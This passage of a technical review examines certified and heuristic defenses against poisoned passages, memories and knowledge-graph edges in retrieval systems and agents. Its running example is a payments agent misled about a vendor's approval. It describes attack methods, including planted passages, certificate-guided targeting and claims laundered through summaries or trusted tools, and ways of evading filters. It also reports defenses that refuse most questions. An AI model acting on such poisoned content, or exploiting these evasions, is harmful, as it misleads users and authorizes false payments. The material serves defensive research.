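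The method also doesn't produce a complete set of communities, which GraphRAG would need before it could write any summaries. It handles one question at a time about chosen nodes, and Jia and colleagues leave open how best to build communities from the answers.

### Choosing the budget

Every certificate assumes a budget for the number of changes an attacker can make, and it guarantees nothing if the attacker exceeds that budget. The unit of the budget also matters, because one passage can add many edges. In the experiment by He on building rules, each planted passage produced nearly ten relations on average, so a certificate against six added edges might not cover even one passage.

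Certifying against more changed edges isn't always better. Jia and colleagues point out that enough changed edges can alter the true communities, in which case the output ought to change. Wang and colleagues certified 40% of test molecules in one dataset against 15 changed edges, but the average molecule had only about 18 atoms, so that many changes might well turn it into a different substance.

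The same problem affects facts that can change legitimately. If a model's answer provably stays the same under any six edits, it also stays the same after six genuine updates. If Quillon passes a new review, one new fact should change the answer to the payment question, but an answer certified against one edit would stay the same. Handling such questions requires a way to tell who made the edit, which no certificate of this kind provides.

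Certificates can also guide an attacker. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, calculate the certified size K(u) of each node u and use it to weight the attack:

weight of node u = 1 / (1 + exp(a × K(u)))

The constant a sets how quickly the weight falls. With a = 1, a node with no certified protection gets about 75 times the weight of one certified against five changes. The attack therefore uses most of its budget on the nodes that are easiest to flip.

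On Cora, with a budget of 20% of the edges, this made four existing attacks 5.6% to 12.2% more effective in relative terms. In one case, it lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy from 62% to 55%. Weighting nodes by their number of neighbors lowered it only to 61%, so the certificates revealed weaknesses beyond those found by counting neighbors.

The attack leaves every certificate valid because it avoids the nodes with strong ones. Keeping the certified sizes secret would offer limited protection, because an attacker with a copy of the model and the graph can calculate them. Wang and colleagues used only 200 noisy copies for attacks on a trained model. Changes chosen for a GCN also worked nearly as well on a simpler GNN, so an attacker may need only a similar model, not an exact copy.

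## Certified defenses for retrieved passages and memories

Isolate-and-vote defenses work in much the same way on retrieved text as on graph edges, with a language model answering separately from each group of passages. The votes are harder to count because a language model can word the same answer in many ways, whereas a graph model picks from a few fixed labels.

### RobustRAG

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present RobustRAG, which they describe as the first defense of this kind with a certificate. It groups adjacent search results and answers from each group separately. Larger groups give the model more to read for each answer, but also give one planted passage a larger share of the votes. In the main tests, the system retrieved ten passages and answered from each one separately. If a passage contained nothing relevant, the model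 replied "I don't know", and the system ignored that reply.

An ordinary vote is enough for multiple-choice questions. For other questions, Xiang and colleagues offer two ways of combining the answers. The first, keyword aggregation, has three steps:

1. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting a word once per answer however often the answer repeats it.
2. Keep the keywords that appear in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know".
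3. Give the model the question and the remaining keywords, without any passages, and ask for a final answer.

Suppose seven passages lead the model to answer that Quillon Freight was rejected, two contain nothing relevant, and a planted one leads it to answer "approved". With n = 8, the threshold is 1.6, so a keyword has to appear in at least two answers to be kept. "Rejected" stays because it appears in seven, and "approved" drops out because it appears in only one.

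The second way, decoding aggregation, combines the passages' predictions each time the model writes a token. The model calculates the next token's probabilities from each passage separately, and the system adds them up for each candidate token. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so one planted passage can reduce the leading token's lead by at most 1. If the clean passages give a token a lead of more than 1, no single planted passage can displace that token. For longer texts, if the lead is below a set minimum, the system uses the token the model would have predicted without any passages, which the attacker can't influence.

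To certify a keyword answer against one planted passage, Xiang and colleagues start with the nine clean passages that would remain if the planted one displaced the tenth. Some keywords will be kept and others dropped no matter what the attacker writes. The remaining keywords are kept only if the planted passage repeats them. The researchers have the model answer with every combination of these undecided keywords, and certify the question only if every answer is correct.

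They tested this with Mistral-7B on 100 questions about recent news from the RealtimeQA dataset. Keyword aggregation answered 71% correctly without an attack, slightly more than the undefended system's 69%. Its certified accuracy against one planted passage in ten was 38%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, an ordinary vote answered 81% correctly without an attack, and its certified accuracy was 71%, so the difficulty of combining free text probably explains much of the gap between 71% and 38%.

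Actual attacks did much less damage than the worst case the certificate allows. When the researchers planted one PoisonedRAG passage per question, keyword aggregation answered 72% correctly, compared with 16% for the undefended system.

### What the 38% covers

RobustRAG's proof covers only the questions that pass certification, 38 out of 100 in this test. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which presents a later defense, overstates this result by describing RobustRAG as proving that responses are always accurate under a bounded attack. Certification also requires clean passages and the correct answer, so it is a way to evaluate a system in advance. When someone asks the payments agent about Quillon, the agent has neither, so it can't tell whether its answer is protected.

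The budget of one bad passage in ten covers only retrieved passages, so an attacker may plant any number in the collection as long as no more than one reaches the top ten. This limit is plausible for web search, where getting one page to rank well is already hard, but much less so for a company's document store. In the original PoisonedRAG tests on Natural Questions, planted passages made up almost all of the retrieved passages. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of the ten retrieved passages are bad.

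RobustRAG does poorly with facts that appear in only one document, such as Quillon's rejection. One clean passage produces "rejected", the planted one produces "approved", and the other eight produce "I don't know". With n = 2, the threshold falls to 0.4, so RobustRAG keeps both words and the model must choose between them without seeing either passage. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the task is feasible only when useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones.

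The low threshold also casts some doubt on the certificates. With these settings, a word that only the planted passage supplies is dropped if at least five of the nine clean passages yield an answer, and kept otherwise. But the published procedure checks only combinations of words from the clean answers, so it seems to miss the attacker's new words when they are kept. Unless the researchers' software handles these cases separately, the 38% may be too high.

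### Choosing passages that agree

Reducing answers to keywords loses information, especially in longer texts. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to trust, then has the model read those passages together. A smaller language model compares each pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.

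The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten retrieved passages, one of which contained a prompt injection. Another language model scored the biographies out of 100.

| System | News questions: no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 | Biographies: no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77% | 49% | 64% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71% | 68% | 70% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
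| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG's guarantee covers which passages the model reads, but not what it answers. The theorem applies when an attacker controls up to a fifth of the retrieved passages. If the contradiction detector makes few enough errors, the chance that the chosen set includes a malicious passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows.

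With m clean passages, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction between two clean answers less than 1/(2m) of the time. That limit is about 6% for eight clean passages out of ten, but only 1.25% for 40 out of 50. The theorem therefore needs both many passages and a detector that errs less often as their number grows. The detector that Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those benchmarks don't measure errors on pairs of short answers, but the results give little reason to assume that the detector meets the limit.

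Checking every set of passages becomes too slow when there are many. For 50 passages, the system draws 20 samples of two passages each, favoring higher-ranked ones, and looks for agreement among the 20 answers. With the paper's weights, a planted passage appears in about 19% of the samples if it is ranked 1st and about 0.1% if it is ranked 50th.

This helps if a high rank is hard to get. Shen and colleagues argue that this is true of web search. In a store that ranks passages by similarity to the question, attackers can often reach the top by copying the question into their passage. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it.

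A defense that favors agreement with older sources can also reject a fact that has changed. *RADAR* (2026) tries to address this for web search. It selects passages with a different graph method that stays fast as the number of passages grows, and it adds the system's previous answer to the graph as a "memory node" whose weight changes with new evidence. An attacker could exploit this updating by presenting a false approval as Quillon's latest status.

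### Guarantees about retrieval and embeddings

RobustRAG needs a separate model call for each group of passages. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object that this takes too much computation for most systems and that RobustRAG requires many passages that can each answer the question alone. Their RAGPart defense works earlier, on the retriever.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments and embeds each one separately. It then averages the embeddings of different combinations of fragments, runs a search with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. This is meant to stop a few carefully chosen words in one fragment from making a document rank highly.

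An older theorem about voting over separate parts of the data inspired this design, but Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply when the system selects several documents by frequency. It would apply if the system retrieved only one document, but that would make the system much less useful. RAGPart therefore has no certificate in normal use. It also offers no obvious protection against a fluent false report about Quillon's review, since every fragment of the report would be relevant to the question.

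Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove a bound in *PRA-RAG*, but it applies to embeddings. Their system retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 sets of three. It maps each set to a point in the embedding space and selects the set whose point is most tightly surrounded by its nearest neighbors, counting enough neighbors to make up more than half of all the sets. The model then answers from a weighted average of that set's three embeddings.

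The proof requires more than half of the sets to be free of poison. This condition holds with one poisoned text, which leaves 35 of the 56 sets clean, but not with two, which leave only 20. Tan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the eight texts in their main tests, which is 1.6 texts. If they rounded up to two, the certificate didn't apply to those tests.

When the condition holds, the theorem limits how far poison can turn the averaged embedding. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, the average bound was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which is wide because 90 degrees normally indicates unrelated texts. Even a narrow bound wouldn't guarantee the answer, because "Quillon is approved" and "Quillon is not approved" probably have very similar embeddings.

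PRA-RAG performed better in tests than its guarantee. On MS-MARCO with the same model, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 1% of questions against PRA-RAG, compared with 12% against RobustRAG and 18% with no defense. PRA-RAG's accuracy under attack was 63%, slightly below RobustRAG's 66%. It took about six seconds per question, while RobustRAG took about 26.

### Signed memories and random samples

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), short for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval, applies similar ideas to agent memory. The defense has two parts. First, a server uses a secret key to sign every entry the agent saves, and the agent ignores entries without a valid signature. This stops an attacker who can write to the database but doesn't have the key. In tests on 15 invented company-policy scenarios, it reduced the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero.

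Signing doesn't protect against the cover letter on Quillon's invoice, because if the agent reads the letter and saves its claim, the server signs the entry like any other. The second part of SMSR is meant for these cases. It retrieves the 20 best-matching signed memories and draws five at random, without replacement. The model answers from those five alone, and the system repeats this until it has five answers. Another language model, the judge, labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither". The system returns an answer with the most common label.

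If t of the m retrieved memories are bad, the chance that a sample of k contains none of them is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Sharma assumes the worst, that every sample with a bad memory produces a malicious answer. With five samples, the chance that at least three are malicious is then at most

10(1 − p)³p² + 5(1 − p)⁴p + (1 − p)⁵

For one bad memory among 20, p is 15/20, or 0.75. The three terms are 0.088, 0.015 and 0.001, which add up to a bound of 10.4%. The bound rises quickly with more bad memories.

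| Bad memories among the 20 | Chance that a sample is clean | Bound on a malicious majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 55.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 39.9% | 68.4% |

To keep the bound below 10%, the system would have to retrieve 21 memories for one bad entry, 39 for two and 57 for three. These need to be legitimate memories that match the question well enough to be retrieved, and a new agent may not have that many. The attack succeeded in 37.8% of trials with 10 legitimate memories and one bad one, and in 8.0% with 20 legitimate memories.

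Sharma also tested an attacker who could only talk to the agent, which then wrote and signed the poison itself. The defense reduced this attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. It required ten model calls per question instead of one and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

The bound applies to a single question, and the system draws new samples each time. If someone asks about Quillon ten times, the worst-case chance of at least one malicious answer is about 66%, and the attacker may need only one approval.

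Sharma argues that RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG can't protect agent memory because they assume a fixed collection. But RobustRAG's proof assumes only a limit on the number of bad passages retrieved, whenever they were written. SMSR needs a similar limit. A persistent attacker can exceed either limit by getting enough bad entries retrieved.

### How a consistent minority wins

SMSR votes on labels because a vote on exact wording can go to the attacker even when most samples are clean. Suppose two samples contain the false memory and both produce "Quillon is approved". The three clean samples produce "I can't find Quillon's status", "There is no record of a review" and "I don't know". The false answer wins with two votes because the clean answers are all worded differently and get one vote each.

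Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect. In one run of the 15 scenarios, a vote on exact wording let the attack succeed 93.3% of the time. Voting on labels instead, with the same answers, reduced this to 13.3%. That rate was low by chance, since the average over 30 repetitions was 37.8%. RobustRAG largely avoids the problem by counting keywords instead of whole answers.

The clean samples in the Quillon example don't contain the answer, and that is likely to be common. If only one memory records the rejection, a sample of five from 20 has a 25% chance of including it, the same as for a single false memory. The system would then usually return "neither". That is safer than approving the payment, but the defense protects the company partly by keeping the agent from using correct information it has stored. The 85% accuracy on ordinary questions suggests that the test questions depended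 less on a single memory.

### Who could label the answers?

The judge is the weakest part of SMSR. Labeling the outputs was easy in the tests because each scenario came with the correct answer and the attacker's intended answer. A deployed system has neither, so the judge would need information that Quillon failed its review in order to label "Quillon is approved" as malicious. If the judge had that information, the company could ask it directly and wouldn't need the memories.

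Sharma reports that two Claude models agreed on 97.6% of 84 labels. This agreement shows that the labels were consistent when the answers were known in advance, but not that a model could assign them without knowing the answers.

A deployed system could use a simpler judge that decides only whether two answers mean the same thing. The system would group the five answers by meaning and return an answer only if at least three agreed. The 10.4% bound would still hold for the attacker's answer, as long as the grouping was accurate and clean samples never produced that answer. The agent would decline to answer more often, and SMSR's measured results might not apply.

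Requiring three matching answers would also fix a gap in the proof, which assumes that the attacker needs more than half of the votes. SMSR's algorithm returns the most common of three labels, so an attacker could tie or win with fewer. Five samples would tie if two were labeled "malicious", two "neither" and one "correct". With seven samples, three "malicious" labels would win outright if the other four split evenly between the other two labels.

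### Can a filter recognize false memories by their content?

Sharma also presents an impossibility theorem for deterministic filters that decide whether the model may see an entry using only the content of the entry and the question. Sharma assumes that the attacker has unlimited resources and can adapt to the filter, and that for any question, some fluent text has an embedding as close to the question's embedding as the attacker needs. The attacker can then write a fluent, relevant entry with a false claim that passes the filter and misleads the agent.

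The proof doesn't quite establish this. The assumption about embeddings means that the retriever will return a suitable text, but not that every filter will accept it. A filter that rejects everything, or just any statement about vendor approvals, would block the attack.

The argument is stronger if the filter must also be useful. Suppose the agent must be able to learn that a vendor has passed a review. The filter then has to accept "Quillon Freight passed its review in March" when it is true. If the filter receives only the sentence and the question, it must also accept the sentence when it is false, because its input is the same in both cases.

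The theorem covers only filters that judge entries one at a time, so Sharma goes too far in concluding that a defense must record where each entry came from. A system can also compare entries with each other, check an outside source or use random samples. SMSR's own sampling bound doesn't depend on the signatures. A signature identifies the system that saved an entry but doesn't show that the entry is true.

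### Paths in knowledge graphs

Graph-learning researchers have certified votes over separate groups of edges. Their models can usually make a prediction from part of a node's neighborhood, but an agent answering a multi-hop question needs every edge on a path. None of these papers calculates how much worse such an agent would perform if the edges were split, though the calculation is simple.

Suppose a hash function assigns each edge to one of T groups, with equal chances. The first edge of a path can go into any group. Each of the other h − 1 edges must then land in the same group, so the chance that a path of h edges stays whole is

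(1/T)^(h − 1) = T^−(h − 1)

With ten groups, the chance that a path stays whole is 10% for Quillon's two-edge path and 1% for a three-edge path. A path that stays whole lies in one group and contributes only one vote. Under the voting formula from the previous section, certifying an answer against one changed edge requires a lead of at least three votes. For three paths to stay whole on average, the graph would need about 30 separate two-edge paths to the same answer, or 300 three-edge paths.

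A company could instead split the source documents into groups and use GraphRAG to build a separate graph from each. A planted document could then affect only one graph and one vote, however many edges it produced. The company could also set its budget in planted documents, which are easier to estimate than planted edges. Paths within a single document would stay intact, but with ten groups, a path that draws on three documents would again survive only 1% of the time. This is a serious drawback because joining facts from different documents is one of the main reasons to use GraphRAG.

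Certification is also harder for agents that make several dependent lookups. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-hop questions to future work and suggest breaking them into simpler questions for RobustRAG to answer. Every step would then need its own certificate. If 38% of lookups were certified and the steps were independent, about 14% of two-step questions and 5% of three-step questions would be certified at every step.

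No one seems to have published a sound certificate for the answers of agents that consult a knowledge graph. A useful certificate would have to cover retrieval, which Zhao and colleagues identify as a critical weakness of these systems. They found that models tended either to reject false triples completely or to let them dominate the answer.

### A doubtful certificate for link prediction

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, comes closest to a certificate for knowledge graphs. It covers link prediction, in which a model fills in the missing entity of a triple. The method makes 100 random copies of the graph, keeps each triple with probability p, and trains a model on each copy. Each model votes for its ten most likely entities, and the entity with the most votes wins. If its share of the votes is p_A, Guo claims that the answer is safe against

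⌊ln(p_A / (1 − p_A)) / (2 |ln(1 − p)|)⌋ changed triples

For p_A = 0.92 and p = 0.7, this gives one. But a triple added by the attacker would appear in about 70 of the 100 copies. If the models for those copies all voted for the attacker's entity instead of the correct one, the correct entity would keep fewer than half of the votes and could lose. The claimed certificate is therefore false for added triples. Deleting a triple has less effect because it is already missing from 30% of the copies.

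The voting rule is also a problem because each model votes for ten entities, so two entities can both receive votes from more than half of the models. A share above 50% therefore doesn't guarantee a win, even before an attack.

The proof in the appendix doesn't resolve either problem. It covers noise added to a classifier's input, and Guo then states that the result "simplifies to" the formula for knowledge graphs without deriving it. Guo also claims protection against five to 15 edits, with 100 copies and p between 0.7 and 0.9. At p = 0.7, protection against five edits would require a vote share above 99.999%. Even a unanimous vote among 100 copies can't establish a share that high, and under Guo's formula it would support protection against only one edit.

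Guo's experiments are separate from the proof. On TransE, the vote reduced one attack's success rate from 92.3% to 8.7%, and an attack that concentrated on well-connected entities succeeded 14.3% of the time. Voting may therefore help in practice, but these results cover only the attacks Guo tried.

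## Filters, provenance and access control

Votes and certificates protect an answer only while poison makes up a small share of what the model reads, and an agent may have just one record of the fact it needs. Other defenses try to keep poisoned entries away from the model or limit what those entries can lead the agent to do. Filters check entries for signs of poison. Provenance and access control depend on where an entry came from and who was allowed to write it.

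### Filters on retrieved passages

Some attackers tune a passage word by word until a particular retriever ranks it highly, and the resulting score may depend on only a few words. Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for passages like this. They alter each passage at random several times, for example by masking some of its words. Each time, they calculate a gradient that measures how the similarity score would respond to small changes in some of the retriever's weights. If gᵣ is the gradient in run r, then

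agreement = ‖mean of gᵣ‖ / √(mean of ‖gᵣ‖²)

Agreement is 1 if every run gives the same gradient. It falls to 0.5 / √0.5, or about 0.71, if the match depends on one word and masking that word in half of the runs reduces the gradient to zero. ProGRank lowers the scores of passages with unstable gradients, and lowers them most near the top of the ranking.

On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, ProGRank reduced the rate at which poison reached the top 50 results to about 30%. Yin and colleagues report that ProGRank also worked against attacks designed to evade it, but they don't assume that all poison is unstable. "Quillon Freight passed its review in March" may well pass this test, because it matches the payment question through ordinary wording, as a genuine record would.

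Several planted passages that make the same false claim can give themselves away differently, because their embeddings tend to lie close together. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, examined 900 attacked questions, and in 862 of them a clustering method put all the retrieved poison in one group. Their filter retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-copies and groups the rest by similarity. It then discards the group with the highest

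suspicion = relevance to the question × log(number of passages + 1) × compactness

With five planted passages per question, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 77% to 87% of questions against an undefended Llama-2-13B, and on 2% to 8% with GuardRAG. With ReliabilityRAG, 30% to 48% of the attacks succeeded. ReliabilityRAG's guarantee covers attackers who control up to a fifth of the retrieved passages.

An attacker who knows about GuardRAG can use passages that cluster less tightly. Splitting the five passages into two differently worded groups succeeded only 6% of the time on HotpotQA. But the attack succeeded 23% of the time when the attacker wrote 15 candidates and used feedback from the defense to choose the five that clustered least.

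GuardRAG also discards only groups of at least three passages, so it cannot remove one planted passage on its own. But genuine passages can form such a group too. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, without any attack, accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% for the original collection. If three documents recorded Quillon's rejection in similar words and one planted passage contradicted them, the filter could remove the three genuine documents and keep the false one.

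Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, check candidate answers against further evidence:

1. Discard passages that share too few words with the question, or suspiciously many, as a passage containing a copy of the question would.
2. Have the model answer from each remaining passage separately.
3. Search again with a question built from each candidate answer, leaving out the passages already used.
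4. Have the model remove unsupported or conflicting claims from the new evidence, write down what it already knows about the question, and answer from both.

Wei and colleagues tested this defense against a mixture of three attacks, using Llama 3.1 8B and five planted passages per question. The attacks succeeded on 5% to 14% of questions across three datasets, compared with 64% to 88% without a defense. In a separate test on HotpotQA, an attacker who knew the limits on shared words used GPT-4o to rewrite the planted passages to fit within them. Ten attempts per question raised the success rate from 20% to 27%.

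The second search is a weak check when an attacker has planted several passages. Even before any rewriting, it returned poisoned passages for 56% of the questions in that test. The model's own knowledge probably helped a lot, since Llama answered 56% to 82% of the questions correctly with no documents, and GPT-4o answered 82% to 94%. The payments agent would have no such knowledge of Quillon, and an attacker could plant another document for the follow-up search to find.

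RAGuard, a defense that He describes, removes retrieved documents one at a time and flags any whose removal changes the answer. This could expose a single planted passage, but it could also flag a genuine document, such as the only genuine record of Quillon's rejection.

### Checks on memories and graphs

A poisoned memory normally has to resemble a future question for the agent to retrieve it. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, uses this requirement to test each entry before the agent saves it. An entry c gets the score

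s(c) = ½ × (highest similarity to any recent question) + ½ × (average similarity to recent questions)

MEMSAD rejects an entry c if its score s(c) exceeds μ + κσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of known good entries, and κ sets how strict the test is. If good entries average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and κ is 2, the limit is 0.56. An entry that repeats a common question almost word for word would probably exceed it.

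For a version that uses only the highest similarity, Gowda proves that any small, continuous change to the embedding that lowers the score also makes the entry less similar to the question, and so harder to retrieve. In tests against AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM, combinations of detectors caught all the poison with no false alarms. Gowda notes that earlier defenses for agent memory, including A-MemGuard, do not formally guarantee detection.

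Replacing words with synonyms evaded MEMSAD and left retrieval almost unchanged. The proof covers smooth movement through the embedding space, but changing a word makes the embedding jump. A poisoned entry needs only to outrank the other memories, which it may do with a score below the limit. The guarantee also fails if the attacker can fill the list of recent questions with misleading ones. If staff often ask about Quillon, a genuine note about its rejection could get a high score, so false alarms may be more common in practice.

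HoG-GRAG, a defense for knowledge graphs described by He, breaks a multi-hop question into ordered steps, checks each step for inconsistencies, and removes entities and relations that seem to be poisoned. An attacker could try to evade it by building a path that is consistent at every step. For example, Review 131 really did end in an approval, but for a vendor other than Quillon. A false edge from Quillon to Review 131 would create a consistent path, because a vendor can have more than one review.

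One proposed protocol compares the dates and confidence of contradictory relations before either enters the graph. Attacks such as KEPo already give the false fact a later date and an authoritative source, so a rule that favors recent, confident claims could select the false one. None of these graph defenses checks the stored values against an outside authority.

### How a claim can lose its origin

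Filters that check only an entry's content have difficulty detecting fluent false claims, so a company can instead restrict who may write to the store. It can make the agents' database connection read-only, as *Oracle Poisoning* recommends, and admit documents only through a logged approval process.

Such restrictions, like SMSR's signatures, are not enough for agent memory, because the agent may copy an outsider's claim into its own notes. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which an untrusted claim can come to look trustworthy:

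- The agent summarizes it. After reading Quillon's cover letter, the agent notes in its own words that the vendor has cleared its review. The note now appears to come from the agent.
- A trusted tool repeats it. The company's invoice reader returns text from the letter, and the agent records the tool as the source.
- Several planted entries agree. The attacker puts the claim in a letter, a web page and a calendar invitation, and a defense that counts matching entries treats them as confirmation.

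Louck's defense, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), records the channel each entry came through and ties the entry's authority to that channel. Content from outside can't justify an action such as a payment. The agent's own notes can inform its decisions but not authorize an action, while entries from users and trusted tools can do both. Anything derived from an untrusted entry also counts as untrusted, including a summary or the output of a tool given the entry as input.

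When an untrusted entry supplies an important value, such as the account to be paid, the action can go ahead only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action. Services run by the same company or drawing on the same data count as one source. Each approval covers one tool, value and amount, and works only once, so an attacker can't reuse it for another payment.

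Louck tested TMA-NM and three other kinds of defense on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action. The last column shows how often it carried out a legitimate action without asking the user when that action depended on an unconfirmed outside source.

| Defense | Attack with visible origin | Attack with hidden origin (average of three methods) | Unconfirmed legitimate actions carried out |
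|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Recording which entries each memory derives from | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Tracking untrusted data within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once the attacker hid the origin, content scoring was no better than no defense. In a separate test, Louck varied the threshold at which a language model rejected suspicious memories. The only setting that stopped every hidden attack also blocked every legitimate action. At the settings that allowed all legitimate actions, at least 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

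The comparison somewhat favors TMA-NM, because Louck built versions of the other defenses for the test. The defense that tracks data within a session assumes that stored memory is clean, so it could not have stopped these attacks.

TMA-NM's 0% also follows almost directly from its rule. The tests gave every entry the correct origin label, and the rule then prevented untrusted entries from authorizing actions. The tests didn't measure how often a real system would label entries correctly. Louck also used an automated checker to confirm the rule in all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots, again assuming correct labels. On a real Mem0 store, which rewrites its entries, poison succeeded in 50% of trials without a defense and in none with TMA-NM.

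An attacker who controls enough trusted sources can still defeat the defense. In Louck's tests, no attacks succeeded when one source was compromised, but 67% succeeded when two independent sources were. Requiring a third source brought the rate back to zero. Stricter rules make users confirm more legitimate actions themselves. When Louck removed confirmation by trusted sources, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

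TMA-NM also does not stop poisoned memories from influencing answers. If the payments agent tells an employee that Quillon is approved and the employee makes the payment, the rule about the agent's actions does not apply. A payment by the agent itself might also get through if the user names Quillon and the poisoned note supplies only the approval. TMA-NM tracks values such as the payee, which in that case came from a trusted user.

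Fei and colleagues found that an untrusted edge in graph-based memory can change which records an agent retrieves. An attacker might add edges that bring up an old approval of Quillon ahead of its recent rejection. Checking the approval's origin would not reveal the attack, because the approval is genuine.

### Defenses combined on UK building regulations

The building-regulations experiment mentioned earlier, from a November 2026 master's thesis by He, tested filtering by origin together with two other defenses. LightRAG had built a graph of 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations from two official documents. The 150 questions mostly asked for specific values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. He registered the hypotheses and success criteria before the first attack.

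Both attacks planted five passages per question. An attack succeeded on a question if at least two of three answers gave the attacker's value and no correct value. Refusals counted as failed attacks. The text attack copied PoisonedRAG's method and succeeded on 33 questions (22%). The graph attack used false relations around entities that several parts of the regulations share, and succeeded on 22 questions (15%).

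He had predicted that the graph attack would do better. Twenty questions were vulnerable only to the text attack and nine only to the graph attack, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing. He also left out the false dates that had helped GRAGPoison most, so the result doesn't show that graphs are generally harder to poison.

With one planted passage, the text attack succeeded only 11% to 16% of the time even though every answer cited the passage, so retrieval was not what limited it. The system gave the model up to 20 chunks of text, so the planted passages appeared alongside the correct ones instead of replacing them. With five planted passages, about 60% of answers lacked the correct value, though many of these didn't contain the attacker's value either.

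The defense had three layers:

- The retrieval layer favored passages from files on an approved list. It recognized each file by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents.
- The graph layer deleted relations that contradicted a table of 145 official values.
- The generation layer used a small language model to compare each sentence of the answer with the sources it cited. If it couldn't confirm a sentence, it withheld the answer and told the user to check the original text.

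He ran all eight combinations of layers on 72 questions poisoned by the graph attack and 78 unpoisoned ones. In the table, refusals count as wrong answers.

| Layers in use | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Unpoisoned questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval | 2.3% | 0.0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
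| Graph | 16.7% | 0.0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Generation | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Retrieval and graph | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Retrieval and generation | 0.0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Graph and generation | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0.0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

He's criterion was that the full three-layer defense should reduce attack success to 7.9% or less, half the undefended rate. Every combination of layers, including the full defense, met this criterion except the graph layer alone. But the four combinations that included the generation layer met it largely by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. No attack succeeded against the full defense, but the system answered fewer poisoned questions correctly than it had with no defense.

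The generation layer withheld answers only because it failed to confirm a sentence, never because it found a contradiction, so it did not detect that the planted claims were false. This was partly because LightRAG cites whole files, so the layer compared each sentence with many unrelated passages. It treated honest questions in much the same way, and accuracy on them fell from 89.7% to 15.4% when it was the only layer in use.

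Accuracy figures for a defended system should count refusals as wrong, because counting only the questions it answers hides how often it refuses. With the retrieval and generation layers combined, the system gave correct answers to 84% of the poisoned questions it answered, but to only 19.4% of all the poisoned questions. According to the thesis, none of the defense papers in its literature review reported a refusal rate.

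A payments agent might reasonably refuse more often than a search tool, because paying Quillon by mistake could do more harm than a delay. But if it refused most legitimate payments, staff would have to make them themselves.

The graph layer had no measurable effect. Its table covered only about half of the questions, and the attack made false claims about when a rule applied instead of changing the number in the rule. The layers also affected one another, which testing each one separately would not have revealed. The retrieval layer alone raised accuracy on poisoned questions by 43.5 percentage points, but by only 14.8 points when combined with the generation layer, which withheld many of the answers the retrieval layer had corrected.

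Attack success rates can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In a small additional test by He, three planted notices announced invented amendments to the regulations. All 18 answers repeated the false value as the current rule, but none counted as a successful attack because each also included a correct value. One answer gave the genuine stair width of 800 mm and then said a 2026 amendment had replaced it with 900 mm, so a reader would follow the invented rule.

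In another test, the model rated its confidence in each answer, but these ratings gave users little warning. Answers with the top rating were correct 91.4% of the time with the clean documents and 61.6% after the text attack.

These results come from one system and one language model, and He both wrote the questions and analyzed the answers. He tested combinations of layers only against the graph attack. He also tried three versions of the poison designed to get past individual layers, and none did better than the original. That is weak evidence of robustness, because the retrieval layer removed every planted passage before the other layers could act. The version aimed at the generation layer was also meant to revise its text using that layer's feedback, but He never connected the feedback to the attack.

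### What the approved list missed

The retrieval layer excluded planted passages because their files weren't on the approved list, whatever the passages said. It would therefore also exclude a genuine new document that nobody had added to the list. This was tested with a real 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it.

| Status of the amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
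| Not in the system | 3 of 20 |
| In the system but not on the approved list | 17 of 20 |
| In the system and on the approved list | 16 of 20 |

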